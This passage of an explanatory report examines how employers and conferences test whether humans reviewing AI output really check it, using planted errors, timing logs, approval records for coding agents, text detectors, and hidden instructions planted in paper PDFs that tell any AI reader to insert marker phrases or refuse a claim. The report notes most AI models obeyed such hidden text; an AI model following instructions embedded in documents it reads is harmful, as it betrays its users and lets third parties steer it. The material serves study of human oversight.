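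For the insurer, a few extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of planting errors. If planting raised an officer's catch rate by 7.6 percentage points, as it did for Becker's students, she would catch about 1.5 more of the 20 errors in 1,000 files. She would cancel that gain if she also wrongly overturned one more correct proposal in every 650.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate that the test is meant to measure. If the insurer plants errors every January and then stops, the January catch rate will probably be higher than the rate for the rest of the year. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, so the benefit should fade once officers notice that errors are rare again. Officers who know about the test may also try harder while it lasts. In earlier research that Becker and colleagues cite, people found more targets when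 they knew a camera was recording them.

Planting a few errors at random all year would be better. The officers' extra alertness would then be part of their normal work, and the catch rate would be measured under the same conditions in which they review the AI's real errors. For an officer who decides 900 files a month, thirty planted errors would add about 3% to the workload.

### Old items and real consequences

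Planted errors become a less reliable test as reviewers learn to recognise them. Crowd workers learn to recognise known-answer questions if the pool is small, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that they flag the repeated ones. If the insurer had only 50 planted files and used 30 a month, an officer would see repeats in the second month, and would recognise files sooner if colleagues talked about them. Suppose the officer who defers half the time recognises 30% of the planted files and treats the rest as usual. Her catch rate rises from 47.5% to 63%, and her estimated deference rate falls from 50% to 34%, although she is no more careful with real claims.

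A planted error can also disrupt real operations. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray machine. Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006) explains that the software should have labeled it as a test image but did not. Staff searched the bags on the belt and found no bomb. The airport closed its checkpoints for about two hours, and the Associated Press' *Security scare disrupts planes* (2006) reported that at least 120 flights were affected. The screener had responded correctly and, according to AviationPros' *glitch caused atlanta airport shutdown*, had pressed the button that should have identified the image as a test.

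At an insurer, the greater danger comes from the planted errors that officers miss. If an officer approves a planted refusal, the claims system records a valid claim as refused, and the patient may get a letter that day. The software could hold the decision on every planted file and restore the correct proposal before the insurer sends anything out. If that step can fail without anyone noticing, as the message did in Atlanta, the insurer should use invented patients instead. Officers may find these easier to recognise, since an invented patient has no earlier claims unless someone writes them, but a missed error would harm nobody.

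## Reviewing time and activity records

Claims software usually records when an officer opens a file, which attachments she views, what she changes and when she decides. Unlike planted errors, these records cover every file and add nothing to her workload. They can sometimes prove that she didn't read something, but not that she formed her own judgment, because she could open every attachment, scroll to the end and still defer to the AI.

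### The least time a file can take

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute. The table applies these speeds to an AI output of 600 words. The last two rows use older estimates that Brysbaert reports.

| Way of reading | Words per minute | Time for 600 words |
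|---|---|---|
| Slow reader | 175 | 206 seconds |
| Average reader | 238 | 151 seconds |
| Fast reader | 300 | 120 seconds |
| Skimming for the main ideas | 450 | 80 seconds |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 55 seconds |

An officer who approves this output after 10 seconds has had time to read about 40 words at average speed. To read all 600 words, she would have needed a speed of 3,600 words per minute, and research that Brysbaert cites shows that people can't read faster than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. So she didn't read the whole output in that visit. The average of 1.2 seconds at Cigna was too short to read almost any text.

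The reviewer may still have known what she was approving. She could have read the file that morning and come back only to record her decision. Knowing standard wording by heart also reduces the minimum reading time, although not always by enough to explain a quick approval. If 450 of the 600 words are standard, the other 150 still take about 38 seconds to read.

The floor also depends on the decision. The officer can overturn a refusal for a missing referral as soon as she finds the referral, which may be in the first attachment she opens. To approve the refusal properly, she has to check every attachment, so a quick approval is more suspicious here than a quick reversal.

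Search warrants in Utah show that whether a review seems long enough can depend on which text is counted. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) covers a study of more than 33,000 applications, which judges typically decided about three minutes after opening them. A typical approved application had 979 words, which take about four minutes to read at average speed. The most important part, the facts of the case, took up only about 465 words, which a judge can read in two minutes. A judge could therefore read the facts in three minutes, but not the whole application.

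An organisation can also derive a floor from its own data. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, did this to remove careless answers from a survey of software developers. The completion times of 379 responses seemed to form a fast group and a slow group, and a response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either. They discarded the 251 responses that took less than 13 minutes. Someone who finished just below the cutoff was almost as likely to belong to the slow group, so such a cutoff is acceptable for cleaning data but is a poor reason to discipline anyone. In claims work, two groups of times might simply reflect easy and hard files, and there would be only one group if every officer rushed.

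### Clicks, edits and eye movements

| Record | What it can rule out | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the file | Full reading, if the time is below the floor | Attention during a longer visit |
| Opening and scrolling | Use of an attachment the officer never opened | Understanding of what was on the screen |
| Edits | Approval of the draft exactly as the AI wrote it | A check of the parts left unchanged |
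| Gaze | Close inspection of an area the eyes never reached | Noticing what was there |
| Mouse paths and copying | Very little | Independent judgment |

An officer who approves the refusal without opening any attachment didn't look for the referral, unless she saw the documents elsewhere, such as in an email. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests a similar check for AI answers that cite sources. People who rely heavily on the answers but rarely click the sources may be relying on the answers too much.

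Edits are harder to interpret, because a correct draft needs none. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. A doctor who signs such notes unchanged after a few seconds probably isn't checking them. But a doctor who corrects several words may still miss a symptom that the software left out, because the draft contains no text about it for her to correct.

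Electronic health records also log reading time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and about the same time replying. They may have been checking the drafts or just had more text to read. The study measured the time and length of the replies but not whether the doctors missed errors, so its results don't show whether either pattern is linked to worse review.

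*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links people's recorded computer activity to their overreliance on AI. In the study, 77 people ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip with an AI that gave them planted misinformation. A browser extension recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers then measured how far the misinformation affected each person's answers.

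In trip planning, people who relied too much on the AI typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times, sometimes edited the text afterwards, and tended to read the task first. In the ranking task, however, some people who relied too much on the AI paused for a long time and questioned it before accepting its answer, so a long pause is not always a sign of independent thought.

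Liu and colleagues sorted short stretches of activity into 154 groups. Of these, 54 passed their checks on separate data, and only 18 of the 54 had a significant link to high or low reliance. The patterns also varied with the task. These results are a good starting point for research, but they describe groups of people and don't justify flagging an individual officer because of her mouse movements.

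Even a record of where a person looked doesn't show what they noticed. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it.

### Whether scrutiny rises with difficulty

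Chess investigators compare a player's thinking time with the difficulty of each position. An insurer can likewise compare the time an officer spends on each file with the file's difficulty. An officer who spends 40 seconds on easy files and 240 seconds on hard ones seems to be responding to their contents, while one who spends 90 seconds on every file may not be.

The comparison needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the officers' own times, since all files look equally easy if everyone rushes. The insurer could ask several people to judge a sample without the AI's proposal and treat the files they disagree on as hard. It should also compare files of similar length, because an officer can easily see which files are long. If the screen shows the AI's confidence, she may slow down only when it is low, which would mean she relies on the AI even to decide what to check.

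A steady pace can also have an innocent explanation. An officer who uses the same checklist for every claim may spend about the same time on each, and an expert may quickly decide claims that others find difficult.

In the Utah data, the correlation between an application's length and the time a judge took to approve it was only 0.069. Some recorded times lasted many hours, presumably because a judge left the application open, and a few such values can hide a real relationship among the rest. When the researchers controlled for other factors, length did have a statistically significant link with time. An insurer would do better to compare median times, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

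A more direct test is whether people look more closely when the AI is wrong. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, 2026) gave 56 medical students and doctors 24 chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card that named the part of the image to check. When the advice was wrong, this group looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often and spent longer on the image. So how much people check depends partly on the screen their employer provides.

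Looking more closely at an AI's advice may not protect a reviewer from being swayed by it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors treated a dummy patient while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They chose drug and fluid doses, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Their eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, so they seem to have noticed something odd about the unsafe advice. But the researchers found no strong evidence that doctors who looked more were less swayed, as measured by how far they moved their doses toward the AI's recommendation. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest effect.

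### Approving requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software can ask a person's permission before running a command or changing a file. Logs of these requests cover far more decisions than most records of human review. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

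Most commands are safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without thinking. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the screen showed one harmless request as a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Subtracting 13.6% from 97%, as in the formula for planted errors, gives a deference rate of about 83%. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people and some testers may not have recognised the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to support its decision to make the automatic check the default, but that interest can't easily explain such a large gap.

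Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 or more requests before seeing it may have been faster and less careful from the start.

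Minimum reading times are almost useless for requests that are quick to read but don't show what they permit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which takes a second to read, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in the script. The paper examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do (some reports involved both).

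People's own reports of how carefully they review are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An employer therefore can't assume that someone who is careful with one kind of decision is careful with another.

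Approval logs can also miss oversight that happens outside the approval step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the overall direction of the work, which could be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of routine commands.

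### Habit, trust or workload

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 repeat reviewers over seven months, covering 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents wrote for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by humans fell.

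Yu and colleagues think that habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust, because trusting reviewers should have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. This argument isn't fully convincing, because a reviewer who approves code has less to comment on than one who asks for changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read just as carefully. The agents also received updates during the period, and the study didn't directly measure whether their code improved. Counting the defects later found in approved code would be a better test.

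The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were more careful. The delay was measured from when the agent submitted its code, so it includes the time the code spent waiting in a queue. The Utah records measure review time better because they start when the judge opened the application, although they still don't show how much of that time the judge spent reading.

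A queue can also be too long for proper review. If an insurer gives an officer 300 files a day, reviewing them at 150 seconds each would take her 12.5 hours. Her quick approvals are then evidence that the insurer has too few officers, and a replacement would have the same workload.

### Padding the record

Officers will probably change their behaviour once they learn that the insurer measures their time. An officer who knows about a 150-second minimum can open a file, answer an email and come back to approve it. She can also scroll through the file if the software tracks scrolling. Her record will then look better even though she reads no more than before.

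Locking the approve button for 150 seconds would have the same weakness, and it would also delay officers who can check a simple claim properly in 60 seconds. An officer who handles 900 such claims a month would spend 22.5 hours waiting.

Review time that rises with a file's difficulty is harder to fake, because an officer has to read the file to learn that it is hard. An officer could still slow down on files that only look complicated, so the insurer should include hard files that look routine. It should also tell officers what it records and why, but keep the exact thresholds private.

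### Limits on monitoring staff

In the EU and the UK, records of what a named officer does on screen are personal data. The employer needs a legal ground for collecting them, must tell staff about the monitoring, and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a suitable ground, because few employees feel free to refuse. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for staff, the employer must assess its impact before starting it. National law can add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council generally has a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

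An insurer can fairly easily justify recording who opened a medical file and when, since it may need those records for security anyway, but it can't assume that it may also use them to discipline staff. Tracking an officer's eyes with cameras all day would be much harder to justify when planted errors can test the same thing. Nagendran and colleagues thought that eye tracking in real hospitals would require less intrusive equipment and a way to address privacy concerns about filming staff and patients.

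The rules on automated decisions protect reviewers too. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply if software dismissed an officer because her review times were too short, even if a manager signed the dismissal without examining the records. The EU's AI Act also lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use of AI.

### Responding to a flag

Most of the officers that a timing rule flags may be careful ones. Suppose one officer in 20 regularly approves files without reading them, and the rule flags 80% of these officers and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 officers, it would flag 40 who do this and 95 who don't, so about 70% of the flags would be wrong.

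The insurer should first check what the record measures. The Utah Judiciary disputes the warrant study and told KSL NewsRadio that its own data showed an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. The study's figure of three minutes is a median, which may explain part of the difference. If a judge decides nine applications in three minutes each and leaves a tenth open for 93, the median is three minutes and the mean is 12. But the judiciary also said it had pointed out errors in the underlying data almost a year before the study was published.

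The next step is to compare the officer's times with those of colleagues who have similar files and workloads. If everyone's times are below the floor, the insurer should reduce the number of files or shorten what officers have to read. It could also stop asking for approvals that rarely matter. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

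Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time. The run length that triggers this inspection has to depend on the AI's accuracy. For example, an officer who never defers but agrees with the AI on 96.6% of files has a better than even chance of approving 100 in a row at some point in a month of 900 files.

If only one officer stands out, the insurer should add planted errors to her queue for a few weeks before drawing conclusions. If she catches most of them, she may just review quickly.

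If she misses most of them, she should see the records and have a chance to respond before anyone decides whether she is at fault, a safeguard that some chess players never got. She may have been reading the attachments in another program that the log doesn't cover, or a manager may have told her to clear the queue by Friday.

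## Reviewers who secretly use another AI

An insurer may hide its AI's proposal from an officer so that the officer decides independently, but the officer can still paste the file into a chatbot and submit its answer. This is the closest parallel in human review to a chess player secretly using an engine. The rules forbid the help, and the insurer pays for a human judgment it doesn't receive.

Such use may be widespread. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.)

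### When two AIs make the same mistake

A second opinion helps only if it is right on files where the first one is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. The same formula applies to any two checkers:

chance that both are wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

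where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the insurer's AI is wrong on 2% of files and the officer's chatbot on 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.1% of files, and the chatbot would miss one of the 20 errors in 1,000 files. But Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in different models' answers. At that level, both are wrong on about 0.86% of files, and the chatbot misses about 9 of the 20 errors.

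The chatbot can also spoil the insurer's tests. An officer who follows it on every file will agree with the insurer's AI equally often whether or not she can see the AI's proposal, so when the insurer compares the two conditions, it will measure her deference rate as zero. Planted errors can also mislead if the insurer makes them by altering correct proposals. In the example, the chatbot is right on about 96% of the files that the insurer's AI gets right, but on only 57% of those it gets wrong. The officer would catch nearly all of the planted errors but just over half of the real ones. Planting mistakes that the AI has actually made would give a more realistic result.

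Consulting a chatbot from a different company gives a reviewer limited help, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim.

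Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed the same 17. Voting among these models could not have produced a correct answer to any of the 17, although errors in the answer key would produce the same result.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes:

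effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine AI judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Groups of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on this and two similar tasks. The figure for people is rough, because Kohli drew their answers from pooled totals instead of tracking individuals, but it suggests that replacing human reviewers with chatbots loses a good deal of independence.

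### How many crowd workers use AI

Researchers pay crowd workers, who do small tasks online, partly because they want human answers. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an earlier summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used an AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reported a figure of about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut AI use by about half.

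Newer estimates vary widely. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the roughly 800 participants came from Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and the researchers promised that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. The 34% includes anyone who had ever used AI this way, so the share of AI-written answers may be much lower.

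*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The samples were small. The 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

Estimates of AI use also vary with the signal measured. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have wanted a chatbot's answer, but others may have been using a translator or moving their own notes.

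Prolific's staff report much better results with the platform's own checker. It caught all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With only 124 human surveys, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as 2.4%. Surveys completed entirely by a chatbot may also be easier to detect than surveys in which a person borrows one answer from a chatbot.

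### Estimating a share without identifying anyone

It is possible to estimate how many texts an AI wrote without knowing which ones. Suppose the word "meticulous" appears in 2% of reviews by people and 20% of reviews by an AI. If it appears in 380 of 10,000 new reviews, or 3.8%, the AI's share s must satisfy

0.02 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s = 0.038

which gives s = 10%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

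This estimate is sound, but it would be a bad basis for accusing individual reviewers. The word appears in 200 of the 1,000 reviews that the AI wrote and in 180 of the 9,000 that people wrote. Someone who accused all 380 reviewers would be wrong about almost half of them and would miss the other 800 reviews that the AI wrote. Chess.com's estimate of cheating in Titled Tuesday has the same limitation, since a surplus of strong performances doesn't show which players cheated.

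The estimate also depends on how reviewers now write without AI. If they have picked up the AI's vocabulary and use "meticulous" in 3% of the reviews they write themselves, the true share is below 5%, about half the estimate.

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences, using many words at once. They estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the text, beyond correcting grammar and spelling. They found no such change in reviews for the Nature journals. The reviews date from soon after ChatGPT appeared, so these figures are much too old to serve as a current estimate.

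### What text detectors get wrong

A conference needs a test that works on a single text before it can accuse one person. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They took human reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped, and had AI models write or polish other versions. The table shows how often four of the detectors labelled a review as AI-written when the AI versions came from newer models and varied instructions.

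| Detector | AI wrote it all | AI expanded a person's points | AI polished a person's review | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, are very good at telling purely human reviews from purely AI ones. Their measured accuracy may be slightly too high, because the old human reviews are public and could have been in their training data. They are less reliable on reviews written by a human and polished with AI, which many conferences allow. If 75,000 reviewers all used AI only for polishing, a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations. *SnapJudge* (2026), a newer detector, flagged none of the purely human reviews in the same collection, but it also often labelled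 polished ones as AI.

Tools that rewrite text to sound human make detection even less reliable. After such rewriting, Pangram labelled only 44.6% of the fully AI-written reviews as AI, though it labelled another 48.2% as mixed. GPTZero still labelled 86.7% of them as AI, but also 65.6% of the polished human reviews. A reviewer who followed the rules but used such a tool to avoid a false accusation would have made one far more likely.

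Non-native English speakers are at particular risk because they have more reason to ask for help with their English. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) cites research from 2023 in which detectors penalised non-native writers, though that finding doesn't give an error rate for today's products. Saha and colleagues didn't compare native and non-native writers, but found false accusations were also a problem when an AI had translated a person's review. A reviewer who thinks through a paper in Korean and has a chatbot translate the review into English could therefore look as if they had never read the paper.

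Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that detectors test for the wrong thing. A reviewer who uploads a confidential paper to a chatbot, reads its opinion and then writes the review by hand has broken most conferences' rules, but the text will look human. They want detectors to report how strong the evidence of a violation is, and to give no verdict when a text is short and there is no record of how the person wrote it.

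### The ICLR 2026 reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can test them. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reported that the company Pangram's detector rated 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half of all the reviews. As a check, the company ran the detector on reviews from 2022, and it rated none of the human-written ones as fully AI-generated.

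Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits from alarming results, but the check on older reviews is good evidence that few of the 15,899 were purely human. Saha and colleagues raise the more serious objection that many may have been partly human. Careful polishing can't explain much of the 21%. Even if every reviewer who wrote their own draft had polished it this way, a 3.1% error rate would account for only about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. But when reviewers give the chatbot the paper or don't tell it to keep the content unchanged, it often adds new points, and Pangram labels about 20% of the results as AI. If half of all reviewers had polished their drafts this way, they would account for about 10 of the 21 points. When an AI expands a person's own points into a review, Pangram usually labels that as AI too.

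The 21% is therefore a better estimate of how many reviews an AI worded than of how many reviewers let an AI judge the paper. Emi argues that reviewers did let AI judge the papers, because reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores. This could also happen if reviewers used AI more often on papers they liked. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) uses a better comparison, of about 9,000 ICLR papers that each had one review labeled human and one labeled AI. The labels came from Pangram, however, so the comparison can't confirm the 21%. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), AI-generated reviews had consistently higher scores than human reviews of the same papers, which gives Emi's argument some support.

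ICLR itself used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine. Its senior reviewers then had to find concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims, before the conference would act. This requirement protects people from a detector's mistakes, but it would miss a fluent and accurate AI review.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to catch some reviewers who broke its AI rules without judging their writing style. It assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned AI, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. The conference didn't impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the second policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the conference's own account, describes the test. For each paper, the organisers drew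 two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, where a person wouldn't normally see it, telling any AI that read it to include both phrases in its review.

The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. They also checked every flagged review by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it. Unlike Regan's z-score, which depends on a model of how honest people play, this test doesn't need a model of how honest people write, because the organisers chose the phrases at random. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had developed the statistical method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*.

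ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. It deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. Of the flagged reviewers, 398 had to review in return for submitting their own papers. The conference rejected their 497 papers, which also punished any innocent co-authors.

The test catches only careless use. Most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in trials, but a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the output. Other measures of AI use under the ban are much higher:

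| Measure | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | about 1.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted AI use in an anonymous survey | 22.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram rated AI-written or mixed | about 48% |

Kim, Deng and colleagues collected the last two figures. The survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught, and others may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules. Light polishing doesn't easily explain Pangram's 48%, because Pangram labelled only about a quarter of polished reviews as AI or mixed in Saha and colleagues' tests. Either many reviewers used AI for more than polishing, or Pangram makes more mistakes on current reviews than it did in the tests.

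The organisers also randomly assigned some willing reviewers to the two policies, and both groups gave almost identical scores. This doesn't show that secret AI use is harmless, because AI use differed too little between the groups for the trial to detect a modest effect. Pangram rated 48% of reviews as human in the group under the ban and 35% in the other, a difference of 13 percentage points. If using AI raised a review's score by 0.3 on the six-point scale, the groups' averages would differ by about 0.04, which is within the trial's margin of error of 0.07.

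NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden instructions in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He said the practice treated reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led the effort at ICML, said reviewers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

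The NeurIPS phrases reportedly included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. One reviewer found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. If NeurIPS didn't draw its phrases at random for each paper, it doesn't have ICML's guarantee against false accusations.

### Decisions without text

If a claims officer only clicks "approve" or "refuse", there is no text for a detector to analyse or for a hidden phrase to appear in. The insurer could require a written reason, but one or two sentences would be too short for a detector to judge reliably, and the officer could read the chatbot's answer and type the reason herself.

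The insurer could instead add hidden text to a plainly valid claim that tells any AI to refuse it. An officer who copies the claim into a chatbot might then refuse it, although anyone who reads it should approve it. A single refusal would prove little, because careful officers make mistakes too. But if an honest officer wrongly refuses 5% of such claims, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she refuses four out of four is about 1 in 160,000. The method would miss an officer who gives the chatbot a photo of her screen, because the hidden text wouldn't appear in it.
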